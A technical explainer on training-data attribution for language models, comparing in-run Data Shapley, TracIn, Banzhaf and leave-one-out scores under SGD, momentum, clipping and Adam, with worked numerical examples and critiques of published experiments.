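In the two-record batch, both Shapley and Banzhaf assign each record half of −0.0625. Leave-one-out assigns the full amount to each record, so it counts that amount twice. Under Beta Shapley, the weight on a pair is $\alpha_2 / (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)$, according to the coefficients in *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026). This is one half only if the two parameters are equal. With $\alpha_1 = 4$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$, the weight is one fifth and each record scores 0.20625.

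A theorem by Guillermo Owen explains why the Shapley and Banzhaf values agree on pairs. It uses player $i$'s expected marginal contribution when each other player joins independently with probability $t$. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives Owen's result that the Shapley value is the average of this quantity over all $t$ from 0 to 1. *Indices of Power in Optimal IDS Default Configuration* (2011) shows that the Banzhaf value is the same quantity at $t = 1/2$. A pair's dividend enters with weight $t$, which is one half both on average and at $t = 1/2$. A triple's dividend enters with weight $t^2$, which averages one third but equals one quarter at $t = 1/2$, so the two values differ on triples.

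The Shapley and Banzhaf values therefore differ only when at least three examples interact. Suppose the validation loss is $(1-w)^3$, the model starts at $w = 0$, and three identical records each move $w$ by 0.2. The first record added lowers the loss by 0.488, the second by 0.296, and the third by 0.152. The Shapley value averages these equally and gives each record 0.312. The Banzhaf value weights them 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which gives 0.308. The gap of 0.004 arises because the triple's dividend is 0.048, and each record receives one third of it under Shapley but one quarter under Banzhaf.

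*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes the Harsanyi set, a family of rules that divide each group's dividend among its members in any chosen proportions. The Shapley value is the rule in this family that divides every dividend equally. All of the rules satisfy efficiency, meaning that the scores add up to the total value. They also give the same scores on the first-order game, because no group of two or more has a dividend there.

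### The second-order formula

The curvature of the validation loss is the simplest source of pair dividends. The Hessian $H_t$ is the table of the loss's second derivatives at $w_t$. It describes how the validation gradient changes when the parameters move. If we write $v$ for the validation gradient, $g_z$ for the gradient of training example $z$, and $G_S$ for the sum of the gradients in coalition $S$, the second-order approximation of the coalition's worth is

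$$U^{(t)}(S) \approx \eta_t \, v \cdot G_S - \frac{\eta_t^2}{2} \, G_S^{\top} H_t \, G_S$$

When we multiply out the last term, every example appears once with itself and every pair appears twice. The dividend of a single example is therefore $\eta_t v \cdot g_z - \frac{\eta_t^2}{2} g_z^{\top} H_t g_z$, and the dividend of a pair is $-\eta_t^2 g_z^{\top} H_t g_j$. Larger groups have none, because no term contains more than two gradients. Giving each example its own dividend and half of every pair's leads to the formula that Wang and colleagues prove as Theorem 4, here with the sign reversed so that a positive score means a lower loss:

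$$\phi_z = \eta_t \, v \cdot g_z - \frac{\eta_t^2}{2} \, g_z^{\top} H_t \sum_{j \in B_t} g_j$$

The Banzhaf value also halves the pair dividends, so it leads to exactly the same formula. Leave-one-out would subtract each pair's term in full.

For the two-record batch, the Hessian is 1 and the gradients sum to −2. The formula gives 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875. This is the exact Shapley value because the validation loss is quadratic, with no terms above second order.

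The second term sums over the whole batch, including $z$, so it covers more than "the interaction between $z$ and the other training points", as Wang and colleagues call it. It also corrects for the effect of curvature on the record's own update. If the batch held only one of the two records, the term would therefore still be −0.03125.

With several parameters, the second term depends on direction. The batch in the previous section had three gradients, (2, 1), (−1, 1) and (2, −1), each with a weight of 0.1, and the validation gradient was (1, 2). Suppose the validation loss curves equally in both directions, with the identity matrix as its Hessian. The batch's gradients sum to (3, 1), and each example's second term is −0.005 times the dot product of its gradient with that sum.

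| Training example | First-order score | Second term | Second-order score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −0.035 | 0.365 |
| B | 0.1 | +0.01 | 0.11 |
| C | 0 | −0.025 | −0.025 |

The first-order scores add up to 0.5, while the second-order scores add up to the exact drop of 0.45. B's score rises at second order because its gradient opposes the others on the first parameter, which reduces their movement in a direction where the benefit is shrinking. C scores zero at first order but negative at second order because it pushes the same parameter further.

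The second term also lets the score respond to copies. Wang and colleagues write that if the training set contains many copies of an example, the interaction term spreads the value among them. Adding more copies to the two-record batch shows the effect:

| Copies in the batch | Loss drop | First-order score of each | Shapley value of each | Leave-one-out score of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21875 | 0.25 | 0.21875 | 0.21875 |
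| 2 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.15625 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.03125 |

Garima and colleagues criticize deletion-based scores because each copy's score almost vanishes, as the last column shows. First-order scores err in the other direction by giving each copy full credit however many others share the update, while the Shapley value divides the gain among the copies.

Wang and colleagues' description applies only where the validation loss curves upwards along the copies' gradient, and only to copies in the same batch. Where the loss curves downwards, each copy raises the others' scores, and neural networks can have both kinds of curvature. If a run draws batches of 16 at random from 320,000 texts, a batch that contains one copy has about a 1 in 21,000 chance of containing a particular second copy. Copies in different batches are never part of the same per-step game. The later copy may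 still score less, but only because training has already reduced the validation gradient, which first-order scores also reflect.

### Integrating along the step

The Aumann–Shapley value, which economists use to share costs, also divides the exact loss change, but without coalitions. We increase the weight of every gradient in the batch from zero to its full value at the same rate, rather than adding whole examples in random order, and credit each example with its part of the loss drop along the way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) identifies this rule with integrated gradients, a method that explains a prediction by following the model's gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one.

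For a training step, the straight line runs from $w_t$ to $w_{t+1}$, and the rule gives

$$\phi_z^{\text{AS}} = \eta_t \, \nabla \ell(w_t, z) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla \ell\big(w_t + \alpha (w_{t+1} - w_t), z'\big) \, d\alpha$$

This is the TracIn term with the validation gradient at the start of the step replaced by the average validation gradient along the step. The scores add up to the exact loss drop by the fundamental theorem of calculus, which inspired TracIn. Connecting consecutive parameters with a straight line restores the theorem's continuous path and divides the loss change within a minibatch exactly.

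In the two-record batch, the validation gradient goes from −1 to −0.5, with an average of −0.75. Each record therefore scores 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, the same as its Shapley value. Any rule that treats identical records alike and distributes the whole 0.375 must give this answer. The batch from the first section is a better test because its two examples differ. Its validation gradient goes from −2 to −1.6, with an average of −1.8, and the gradients of A and B are −1 and −3. With a learning rate of 0.1, A scores 0.18 and B scores 0.54, again equal to their Shapley values.

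The match holds for every quadratic validation loss. The gradient of such a loss changes at a constant rate along the line, so the average is the gradient at the midpoint of the step, $v - \frac{\eta_t}{2} H_t \sum_{j \in B_t} g_j$. Its dot product with $\eta_t g_z$ is the formula of Theorem 4. Second-order in-run Shapley is therefore, to second order, TracIn with the validation gradient taken at the midpoint of the step.

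Beyond second order, the two rules can disagree. With the same loss $(1-w)^3$ and two examples that move $w$ by 0.2 and 0.4, the Shapley values are 0.32 and 0.616, while the path rule gives 0.312 and 0.624. If the owner of the larger example split it into two halves that each moved $w$ by 0.2, the halves' Shapley values would add up to 0.624, a gain of 0.008, and the other example's value would fall by the same amount. Splitting would not change either owner's total under the path rule.

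In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell and colleagues (2023) used the same integral to decompose a model's output instead of its loss. They held the training gradients fixed during each step and integrated the test point's gradient along the line between consecutive parameters. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) generalizes this to steps that sum the gradients of many training examples. Neither decomposition requires defining a cooperative game. The path integral also takes far less computation than an exact Shapley value, because it needs the validation gradient at a few points along the step rather than the worth of every coalition.

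### How much the second order changed for GPT-2

Wang and colleagues tested both orders in an experiment with paraphrases. They took a passage from the training data and asked GPT-4 for versions that resembled it less and less. One passage, from Wikipedia, described how a Malaysian musician recruited a new line-up for his band, and its most distant version was a story about a classical violinist who tries jazz. They used each version as a validation example and recorded where the original passage ranked among about 320,000 training texts. They averaged the ranks over three sets of texts.

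The comparison also included two other methods. An influence function estimates leave-one-out scores from the final model, and BM25 ranks texts by the words they share. All four sets of scores put the original first when the validation text contained it or paraphrased it closely. They differed on the two more distant versions:

| Method | Average rank for a heavy paraphrase | Average rank for a text on a similar topic |
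|---|---|---|
| First-order in-run Shapley | 32.3 | 145.6 |
| Second-order in-run Shapley | 32 | 141.6 |
| Influence function | 39.3 | 292 |
| BM25 | 1.6 | 20,917.3 |

The version Wang and colleagues published in 2025 has the same figures as the 2024 preprint. With three sets of texts, the difference between 32.3 and 32 is a single place in one ranking. For similar topics, the second-order Shapley value ranked the original an average of four places higher out of 320,000.

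Wang and colleagues conclude that copyright owners may deserve royalties even when a model's output doesn't resemble their work. The ranks only partly support this. A passage about a band can be among the most useful texts for predicting a story about a violinist, but its rank doesn't show how large its share is. In addition, GPT-4 wrote the stories, so the experiment did not trace any output from the trained GPT-2 model.

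The difference between the two orders may be small because close copies of a text were rarely in the same batch. Training for 20,000 steps with batches of 16 would use about 320,000 texts. If each text appeared only once, its score came from a single step, and its interaction term involved just 15 other texts chosen at random.

Most other comparisons also found little benefit from going to second order. The preprint reported relative errors below 10% for the first-order approximation of a step's loss change and below 4% for the second-order one, but the published version reports correlations instead and finds no notable improvement from the second-order term. On a small image dataset with deliberate labelling errors, the probability of ranking a mislabelled image below a correct one was 0.678 with the first-order approximation and 0.680 with the second-order one, a difference far smaller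 than the variation between runs. In the data-filtering experiment, either approximation saved about a quarter of the training steps.

Larger learning rates should make the second term more important, because it grows with the square of the rate. Wang and colleagues compared their scores with Shapley values estimated by sampling coalitions. The rank correlation was 0.99 at a learning rate of 0.0006 and 0.79 at 0.005, a rate well above the usual range for training language models. They give one figure for both orders at each rate, so the second term apparently did little to prevent the decline.

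One experiment showed a larger difference between the first and second orders. Wang and colleagues took validation texts from one domain of the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, and measured what fraction of the 1,000 highest-scoring training texts came from the same domain. They divided this fraction by the domain's share of the whole collection, so a result of 10 means ten times as many as chance would give. The second order gave a higher result than the first in 14 of 16 domains. The result rose from 14.5 to 18.9 for Wikipedia, from 10.4 to 16.6 for PubMed abstracts, and from 8.7 to 15.3 for the Project Gutenberg books, but fell from 30.5 to 29 for GitHub. Wang and colleagues don't discuss the gap between the two orders or give error margins for these results. Still, the improvement is consistent enough that we can't conclude from the paraphrase ranks alone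 that the interaction term is negligible.

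## Does the equality hold for momentum, Adam and other training rules?

Under plain SGD, TracIn and first-order in-run Shapley agree because the update is a sum with a separate term for each example. But developers rarely train large models with plain SGD. They add momentum and weight decay, limit the length of the gradient, and usually use Adam, which scales the step separately for each parameter.

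To first order, the worth of a coalition $S$ is $-v \cdot \Delta(S)$, where $v$ is the validation gradient and $\Delta(S)$ is the parameter update the coalition produces. The two methods agree whenever $\Delta(S)$ is a sum of one update per member, and no member's update depends on which other members are in the coalition.

The equality fails when the update contains a number that depends on the whole coalition, such as the divisor of an average, a clipping factor, or Adam's scaling. We can restore the equality by fixing that number at its value in the real run, but the Shapley axioms don't determine whether we should.

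### Averaging over the coalition

The simplest case is the choice of divisor for the summed gradients. Let $x_i$ be the learning rate times the dot product of example $i$'s gradient with the validation gradient, before division by the batch size. If each coalition's summed gradient is divided by the coalition's own size, its first-order worth is the average of its members' $x$ values.

To find the Shapley value, suppose the $n$ examples in the batch arrive in random order. Example $i$ is equally likely to arrive in any position $k$. If it comes first, it contributes $x_i$. Otherwise the $k-1$ examples before it are a random selection from the rest, so their expected average is $\bar{x}_{-i}$, the mean of all the others. When $i$ joins, the expected average changes by

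$$\frac{(k-1)\,\bar{x}_{-i} + x_i}{k} - \bar{x}_{-i} = \frac{x_i - \bar{x}_{-i}}{k}$$

Averaging over the $n$ positions gives

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\left[x_i + (x_i - \bar{x}_{-i})(H_n - 1)\right], \qquad H_n = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \ldots + \frac{1}{n}$$

With a fixed divisor, the score would be just $x_i / n$. For the three-gradient batch with a learning rate of 1, the $x$ values are 4, 1 and 0:

| Example | Fixed divisor, any semivalue | Own size, Shapley | Own size, Banzhaf | Own size, leave-one-out |
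|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.33 | 2.31 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.06 | −0.08 | −0.33 |
| C | 0 | −0.69 | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| Sum | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0 |

(The earlier calculation with this batch used a learning rate of 0.3, which made every score there 0.3 times as large.) The semivalues now disagree, even about whether B helped. B's gradient lowers the validation loss, but less than A's does, and including B dilutes A's gradient.

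Dilution matters more in larger batches because $H_n$ grows with $n$. In a batch of 16, an example gets a positive score only if its $x$ is more than about 70% of the mean of the others, assuming that mean is positive. Dilution doesn't change the order of examples within a batch, but it can change comparisons across batches, because an example scores higher when the rest of its batch is less useful.

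The fixed divisor suits a method that analyzes a single run because it measures each example's part in the actual update. Averaging over the coalition's own size would instead measure the effect of training on a smaller batch.

### Momentum and weight decay

With momentum, each step also repeats part of the previous ones. If $g_z$ is the gradient of example $z$, a common version of the rule is

$$m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + \sum_{z \in B_t} g_z, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t m_t$$

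where $\beta$ is often 0.9. Suppose the players are still the examples in the current batch. Every coalition then makes the move $-\eta_t \beta m_{t-1}$, including the empty one. This move cancels from every marginal contribution, so each example's score for the step is the same as under SGD. But the scores add up only to the part of the loss drop that the current batch caused. If the gradients stay constant and $\beta$ is 0.9, nine tenths of each move eventually comes from earlier batches.

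To credit those batches, we can include their examples as players and keep their gradients as they were in the run. The game is still additive, because $m_t$ is a sum of past gradients with shrinking weights. When we collect all the later effects of using example $z$ at step $s$, its score for that use is

$$\nabla \ell(w_s, z) \cdot \sum_{t=s}^{T-1} \eta_t \beta^{t-s} \, \nabla \ell(w_t, z')$$

If the one-parameter model trains on A and then on B, with a learning rate of 0.1 and $\beta = 0.9$, A moves $w$ from 0 to 0.1 and scores 0.2 at the first step. At the second step, 0.9 of A's gradient remains in the momentum and the validation gradient is −1.9, which adds 0.171 to A's score. B scores 0.551. A's total is 0.371, but a scoring rule that ignored momentum would give it only 0.2.

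Applying TracIn's derivation to the momentum update gives the same scores as first-order in-run Shapley. The formula differs from the original one because the training and validation gradients now come from different steps.

Weight decay shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step by adding a move of $-\eta_t \lambda w_t$, where $\lambda$ is a small constant. This move doesn't come from any example. If $w$ is 0.4, the learning rate is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, decay moves $w$ by −0.004, away from the validation target of 2, and raises the validation loss by about 0.0064. An analyst can leave this amount out of the scores or divide it equally among the examples in the batch. Dividing it makes the scores add up to the first-order loss drop, but each score then includes part of a change that would have happened without the examples. Neither choice affects the ranking within a batch.

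### Gradient clipping

Developers often clip gradients to prevent an unusual batch from causing a very large step. If the batch's gradient is longer than a set limit, clipping shortens it to that limit and keeps its direction. The shortening factor depends on all the gradients in the batch together, so the game is no longer additive.

For example, clipping might limit the summed gradient of the three-gradient batch to a length of 2, with each gradient still weighted by 0.1. The full sum, (3, 1), has a length of about 3.16, so clipping multiplies it by 0.632 and reduces the first-order loss drop from 0.5 to 0.316. If we clip each coalition's summed gradient separately, the Shapley values are 0.283 for A, 0.104 for B and −0.070 for C. C has no first-order effect by itself, but its value is negative because it lengthens the sum whenever A is present, and clipping then shrinks A's useful gradient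 more.

If every coalition instead uses the real run's clipping factor of 0.632, the game is additive again and the scores are 0.253, 0.063 and 0, which are the original TracIn scores multiplied by that factor. Some forms of private training clip each example's gradient separately before summing the gradients. This causes no interaction between examples, and the clipped gradient replaces the original in the formula.

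### Adam's scaling

Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1 - \beta_1) g_t, \qquad s_t = \beta_2 s_{t-1} + (1 - \beta_2) g_t^2$$

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{s_t} + \epsilon}$$

$g_t$ is the batch's gradient, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Adam applies the square, the root and the division to each parameter separately, and it corrects both averages early in the run because they start at zero. The numerator works like momentum and keeps the game additive, but the denominator breaks additivity because it contains the square of a sum.

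The effect is greatest at the first step. After the correction, the two averages are $g_1$ and $g_1^2$, so every parameter moves by almost exactly the learning rate, however large its gradient is. In the one-parameter model at $w = 0$, A alone, B alone and both together would each move $w$ by 0.1, so all three coalitions have a first-order worth of 0.2.

| Rule at Adam's first step | A | B | Sum |
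|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, scaling recomputed for each coalition | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Leave-one-out, scaling recomputed for each coalition | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any semivalue, scaling fixed at its value in the run | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.2 |

Both Shapley calculations divide the whole 0.2 between A and B. Recomputing the scaling gives them equal credit because either one alone would have produced the same step. Holding the scaling fixed gives B three times as much credit as A because B's gradient is three times as large.

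Later in the run, the choice usually matters less. With the usual $\beta_2$ of 0.999, the current batch contributes only a thousandth of the new average, so the denominator hardly depends on which examples take part. Fixing it gives an additive game, and the score for the current step is

$$\phi_z = \frac{\eta_t (1 - \beta_1)}{b} \, \nabla \ell(w_t, z') \cdot \frac{\nabla \ell(w_t, z)}{\sqrt{s_t} + \epsilon}$$

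This is a TracIn term in which parameters with small recent gradients get larger weights. The weights can change whether an example appears to help. In the three-gradient batch, suppose the second parameter's gradients have recently been four times as large as the first's, so the parameters get weights of 1 and 1/4. A's dot product with the validation gradient then falls from 4 to 2.5, B's falls from 1 to −0.5, and C's rises from 0 to 1.5.

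Garima and colleagues anticipated this in 2020, when they wrote that the TracIn formula would have to change for optimizers such as Adam, AdaGrad or Newton's method, and that the first-order approximation would remain valid as long as the steps were small. (Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the training loss's Hessian. If we fix that matrix, the TracIn term has the same form as an influence function.) But they also expected TracInCP to keep its form under other optimizers. If an analyst takes that to mean using plain gradient dot products at the checkpoints of an Adam run, the scores leave out the weights that made B harmful and C useful.

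LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning data that Mengzhou Xia and colleagues introduced in 2024, adjusts for Adam by replacing the training gradient with the update Adam would make from it, given the running averages stored at a checkpoint. It then measures the cosine similarity between this update and the validation gradient. Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the two vectors, so the scores are useful for ranking examples by direction but no longer add up to a loss drop, even approximately.

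### An in-run Shapley value for Adam

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their fast method for computing the dot products doesn't extend directly to Adam because of its normalization. They recommend using the SGD formula instead and say it worked in their experiments. Meng Ding and three colleagues disagree in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* and propose a formula for Adam itself. Their paper appeared as a preprint in January 2026 and then at an ICLR 2026 workshop.

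Their main result, Theorem 4.1, has a problem. With the sign reversed so that positive means helpful, the score it gives to example $z$ at step $t$ is

$$\phi_z = \eta_t \, \nabla \ell(w_t, z') \cdot \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{s_t} + \epsilon}$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $z$. If $m_t$ and $s_t$ are the averages after the batch update, every example in the batch gets the same score, equal to the first-order loss drop of the whole batch. If they are instead the averages after an update on $z$ alone, as the appendix suggests, the scores differ between examples but still aren't Shapley values. At Adam's first step in the one-parameter model, both readings give A and B 0.2 each, so the scores sum to 0.4, twice the actual total.

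The proof assumes that $z$ makes this same contribution to every coalition. Under Adam's own rule, the contribution can vary, since B adds 0.2 to the empty coalition but nothing once the coalition includes A. The "fixed-state assumption" that Ding and colleagues mention would make the contributions equal, but the theorem doesn't explicitly include it.

The appendix reaches a more useful formula. It approximates the denominator by a straight line around its value at the previous step, $D_t = \sqrt{s_{t-1}} + \epsilon$, which adds a correction containing the square of $z$'s gradient. It then multiplies everything out and drops all terms beyond the first power of that gradient, including the correction. What remains is

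$$\phi_z \approx \eta_t \, \nabla \ell(w_t, z') \cdot \frac{c_1 m_{t-1}}{D_t} + \eta_t \, \nabla \ell(w_t, z') \cdot \frac{c_2 \nabla \ell(w_t, z)}{D_t}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are $\beta_1$ and $1 - \beta_1$ with Adam's correction for early steps. The second term is a scaled gradient dot product, which is what TracIn's derivation gives for Adam if we fix the scaling. Apart from the batch-size factor, it is also the Shapley value of the additive game described above.

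The first term comes from earlier batches and is the same for every example in the current one. A Shapley value for the current batch would leave it out, because that part of the update happens even for the empty coalition. Giving it to all $b$ examples counts the momentum $b$ times. This doesn't affect rankings within a step, but it can affect them over a whole run. An example can gain credit just because its batch came when the accumulated momentum was already lowering the validation loss.

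The formula slows training only slightly. On GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, training processed 92.4 examples per second without the scores and 87.9 with them. Computing a separate Adam update for each example reduced the speed to 25.6 and used two and a half times as much memory.

### How much better are the Adam scores?

Ding and colleagues measured how much the validation loss changed after an explicit one-step Adam update and compared this with the predicted scores. The correlation was 0.999 for the Adam formula. For the SGD formula, it is reported as 0.84 in one of the paper's figures but 0.74 in the introduction. The Adam formula's correlation stayed above 0.96 at all the learning rates they tried, from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³.

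The 0.999 confirms that the Adam formula predicts a single small step well, as we should expect from a first-order approximation of that step. The comparison doesn't involve retraining without an example, and Ding and colleagues don't name the model or dataset they used. The simplified formula from the appendix had a correlation of 0.98 with the full one. In the first ten steps, the correlation over 50 examples was only 0.75, because the current gradient influences Adam's denominator most early in training.

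The abstract gives a much lower correlation of 0.11 between SGD-based scores and true contributions under Adam. The experiments section doesn't report this number for any test. It probably comes from a plot that compares scores from two separate runs, one with SGD and one with Adam. If so, the relevant figure is 0.84 or 0.74, because 0.11 doesn't measure how well the SGD formula approximates contributions within one Adam run.

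They also estimated retraining-based Shapley values under SGD and under Adam, and found a correlation of only 0.058 between the two sets. They conclude that an example's value depends on the optimizer. It probably does, but such estimates are noisy, and the paper doesn't report how well two sets of estimates for the same optimizer agree. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the optimizer rather than chance.

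A second test repeated the paraphrase experiment on a smaller scale. Ding and colleagues trained DistilGPT-2, a model with 82 million parameters, on part of a Wikipedia dataset and ranked the original sentence among about 1,000 training texts:

| Validation text | SGD formula | Adam formula | Influence function | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened or lightly edited copy | 166.4 | 3.4 | 140.8 | 1.0 |
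| Paraphrase | 150.0 | 6.6 | 151.8 | 1.4 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 192.6 | 96.6 | 152.6 | 169.8 |
| Similar topic | 233.0 | 69.4 | 150.4 | 328.4 |

The Adam formula did far better than the SGD formula on every kind of text. But the SGD formula ranked the source of a near copy only 166th out of 1,000, which is surprising because it ranked such a source first out of about 320,000 in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The models, texts and amounts of training differed, and Ding and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. Their result may overstate how much worse the SGD formula does than the Adam formula in larger runs.

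The third test removed training examples and measured the effect on accuracy. Ding and colleagues used 5,000 sentences from SST-2, a dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, with AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay, and computed Adam-based scores. They then removed the lowest-scoring examples, retrained, and compared the result with removing the same number at random. For SGD, they repeated the procedure with SGD-based scores and retrained with SGD and momentum. The table gives average accuracy over three runs:

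| Share removed | AdamW, lowest scores removed | AdamW, random removal | SGD, lowest scores removed | SGD, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| 20% | 87.2% | 86.8% | 82.3% | 77.1% |
| 30% | 86.8% | 86.0% | 71.2% | 67.6% |

Ding and colleagues treat the lower accuracies under SGD as evidence that Adam-based scores are better for pruning. But the experiment changed the optimizer and the scores at the same time, and the models trained with SGD were also much less accurate after random removal. The SGD-based scores improved accuracy over random removal by 2.6 to 5.2 percentage points, compared with 0.3 to 1.7 for the Adam-based scores. The smallest gain is about three of the 872 validation sentences. To test whether the Adam formula selects better data for Adam, they would need to prune the same dataset with each set of scores and retrain with AdamW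 both times.

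## What did the in-run method change in practice?

At first order, in-run Data Shapley made an existing score practical to compute for larger models. In 2020, Garima and colleagues defined the score as a sum over every training step, but they calculated the full sum only for a network of 240,000 parameters that recognizes handwritten digits. For larger models, they used a few saved checkpoints and only the last layer. Wang and colleagues compute every term while the model trains, without restricting the gradients to one layer, and this adds about 8% to the training time of GPT-2. But developers have to choose the validation examples before training starts.

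### What a few checkpoints miss

TracInCP assumes that training uses each example once between checkpoints. This holds if the developer saves a checkpoint after every epoch (one full pass through the data) and the analyst uses all of them. Garima and colleagues tested TracInCP on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They trained for 270 epochs but used only every 30th checkpoint, so TracInCP had nine terms for each image, while TracIn would have had 270. They say that only the sum of the scores depends on the assumption, and that TracInCP is useful without it.

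The assumption can fail in the opposite way when developers train a language model. A run may use each text only once in total, but TracInCP adds a term for that text at every checkpoint.

The one-parameter model shows how large the error can be. Suppose it trains on A and then on B at a learning rate of 0.1, which moves $w$ from 0 to 0.39. TracIn gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 0.551. With a checkpoint at $w = 0.39$, the scores are 0.098 and 0.420, because all the gradients have shrunk by then. If the developer saves the only checkpoint later, when other examples have moved $w$ to 1.5, A's score is −0.025, which makes A look like an opponent even though its only update lowered the validation loss.

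Garima and colleagues tested how closely TracInCP, which uses only checkpoints, matches TracIn on the MNIST handwritten digits, where they could compute TracIn at every step. They correlated the two methods' scores for 100 test images. A single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed with TracIn better than the final one did. Adding checkpoints improved the agreement, especially if the loss was falling quickly at those points. They also report a correlation of 0.978, but it is between the first-order estimate of each step's loss change and the actual change, not between TracInCP and TracIn.

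For finding mislabelled digits, the checkpoints cost little. TracIn found the errors after fewer inspections than TracInCP, but not by a large margin.

The choice of checkpoints also affects which examples rank highest. On CIFAR-10, more mislabelled deer and frogs appeared near the top with the 30th checkpoint, and more mislabelled trucks with the 150th, probably because the model learns different classes at different times. Garima and colleagues recommend choosing checkpoints where the loss falls steadily and avoiding the start of training, where it fluctuates.

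That advice could hide an early contribution. Wang and colleagues tracked the scores of different kinds of text over the first 10,000 steps of training GPT-2, using a mathematical text for validation. General web pages helped during the first few steps, then their total score turned negative, and finally they contributed almost nothing. Wang and colleagues suggest that general text teaches the model basic grammar and common knowledge early on. An analyst whose first checkpoint came after that stage would have missed the benefit.

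Wang and colleagues' test with mislabelled images gives some evidence that using every step helps. LESS, which used five checkpoints, scored 0.55, compared with 0.678 for first-order in-run Shapley and 0.5 for random scores. But LESS also compressed each gradient to 2,048 numbers and ignored gradient length, so using only five checkpoints may not explain the whole difference.

### Scoring with only the last layer

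A network's gradient is its layers' gradients placed end to end. The dot product of two such gradients is therefore a sum with one term per layer, and a calculation that uses only the last layer leaves out all the other terms.

In the three-gradient batch, suppose the first parameter belongs to an early layer and the second to the last layer. The validation gradient is still (1, 2).

| Training example | Gradient | Dot product, both layers | Dot product, last layer only |
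|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| B | (−1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| C | (2, −1) | 0 | −2 |

If we use only the last layer, B seems as useful as A, and C seems harmful. These numbers, multiplied by the learning rate, are still exact Shapley values, but for a game in which the update changes only the last layer.

Wang and colleagues cite two papers against this shortcut. In *First Is Better than Last for Training Data Influence* (2022), Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues suggest that the last layer may have a strong "cancellation effect", in which different examples get large scores of opposite sign. For instance, if two examples score 5 and −4.9, together they lower the loss by only 0.1, and a 2% error in either score is about as large as the whole drop. Andrea Schioppa found in 2024 that the choice of layers can distort attribution scores.

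Wang and colleagues attribute the influence function's weaker results in the paraphrase experiment to noise in leave-one-out estimates. Layer choice could also have lowered the original passage's rank, because they computed the influence function only on GPT-2's last linear layers.

### Multiplying gradients without forming them

Garima and colleagues used checkpoints and single layers because the full calculation needs a separate gradient for every training example. Ordinary training doesn't produce these gradients, because the software processes a batch together and computes only their sum. Computing them by processing the examples one at a time would take 16 backward passes for a batch of 16, instead of one.

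Wang and colleagues use a technique they call the ghost dot-product, which calculates the dot product of two gradients without calculating either gradient.

Most of a language model's parameters are in linear layers. A linear layer multiplies a list of numbers $a$, the activations, by a table of weights $W$ to get its outputs. The backward pass computes a second list $e$, the backpropagated error, which gives how much the loss would change if each output rose slightly. A weight that connects input $j$ to output $k$ affects the loss only through that output, and in proportion to that input, so the slope of the loss with respect to that weight is $a_j e_k$. The gradient for the layer is the table of all these products, known as the outer product of $a$ and $e$.

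If the validation example has activations $a'$ and error $e'$, the dot product of the two gradients is

$$\sum_{j,k} (a_j e_k)(a'_j e'_k) = \Big(\sum_j a_j a'_j\Big)\Big(\sum_k e_k e'_k\Big) = (a \cdot a')(e \cdot e')$$

For example, a layer might have three inputs and two outputs:

| | Activations | Error | Gradient, one row per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | (1, 2, 0) | (2, −1) | (2, −1), (4, −2), (0, 0) |
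| Validation example | (3, 1, 1) | (1, −1) | (3, −3), (1, −1), (1, −1) |

Multiplying matching entries of the two gradients gives 6 + 3 + 4 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 15. The shortcut needs only the activations, whose dot product is 3 + 2 + 0 = 5, and the errors, whose dot product is 2 + 1 = 3. Multiplying these two dot products also gives 15. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the shortcut replaces a dot product of about 2.4 million terms with two that have 3,840 terms in total. Adding the results for all the layers gives the dot product for the whole network.

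Training already produces the activations and errors for each example separately. The software backpropagates the sum of the batch's losses, but one example's outputs don't affect another example's loss, so each error is the same as if the example had been alone. (Batch normalization, which many image networks use, would break this because it mixes the examples in a batch. GPT-2 doesn't use it.)

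A text passes through the layer as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every token has its own activations and error, and the text's gradient is the sum of its tokens' outer products. The dot product of two texts therefore includes every pair of tokens, one from each text:

$$\sum_{p=1}^{L} \sum_{q=1}^{L} (a_p \cdot a'_q)(e_p \cdot e'_q)$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in each text. If the training example in the table had a second token with activations (0, 1, 1) and error (1, 0), pairing that token with the validation token would add 2 × 1 = 2, for a total of 17.

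The shortcut is less useful for long texts because the number of token pairs grows with the square of the length. By Wang and colleagues' rule, pairing tokens saves memory only if $2L^2$, where $L$ is the text's length in tokens, is smaller than the number of weights in the layer. Their texts had up to 1,024 tokens, so $2L^2$ could reach about 2.1 million. In GPT-2 Small, the layers with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs have slightly more weights than that, but the layers with 768 inputs and 768 outputs have only about 590,000. For texts of that length, forming each text's gradient from its activations and errors takes less memory in these smaller layers, and it still doesn't require another backward pass.

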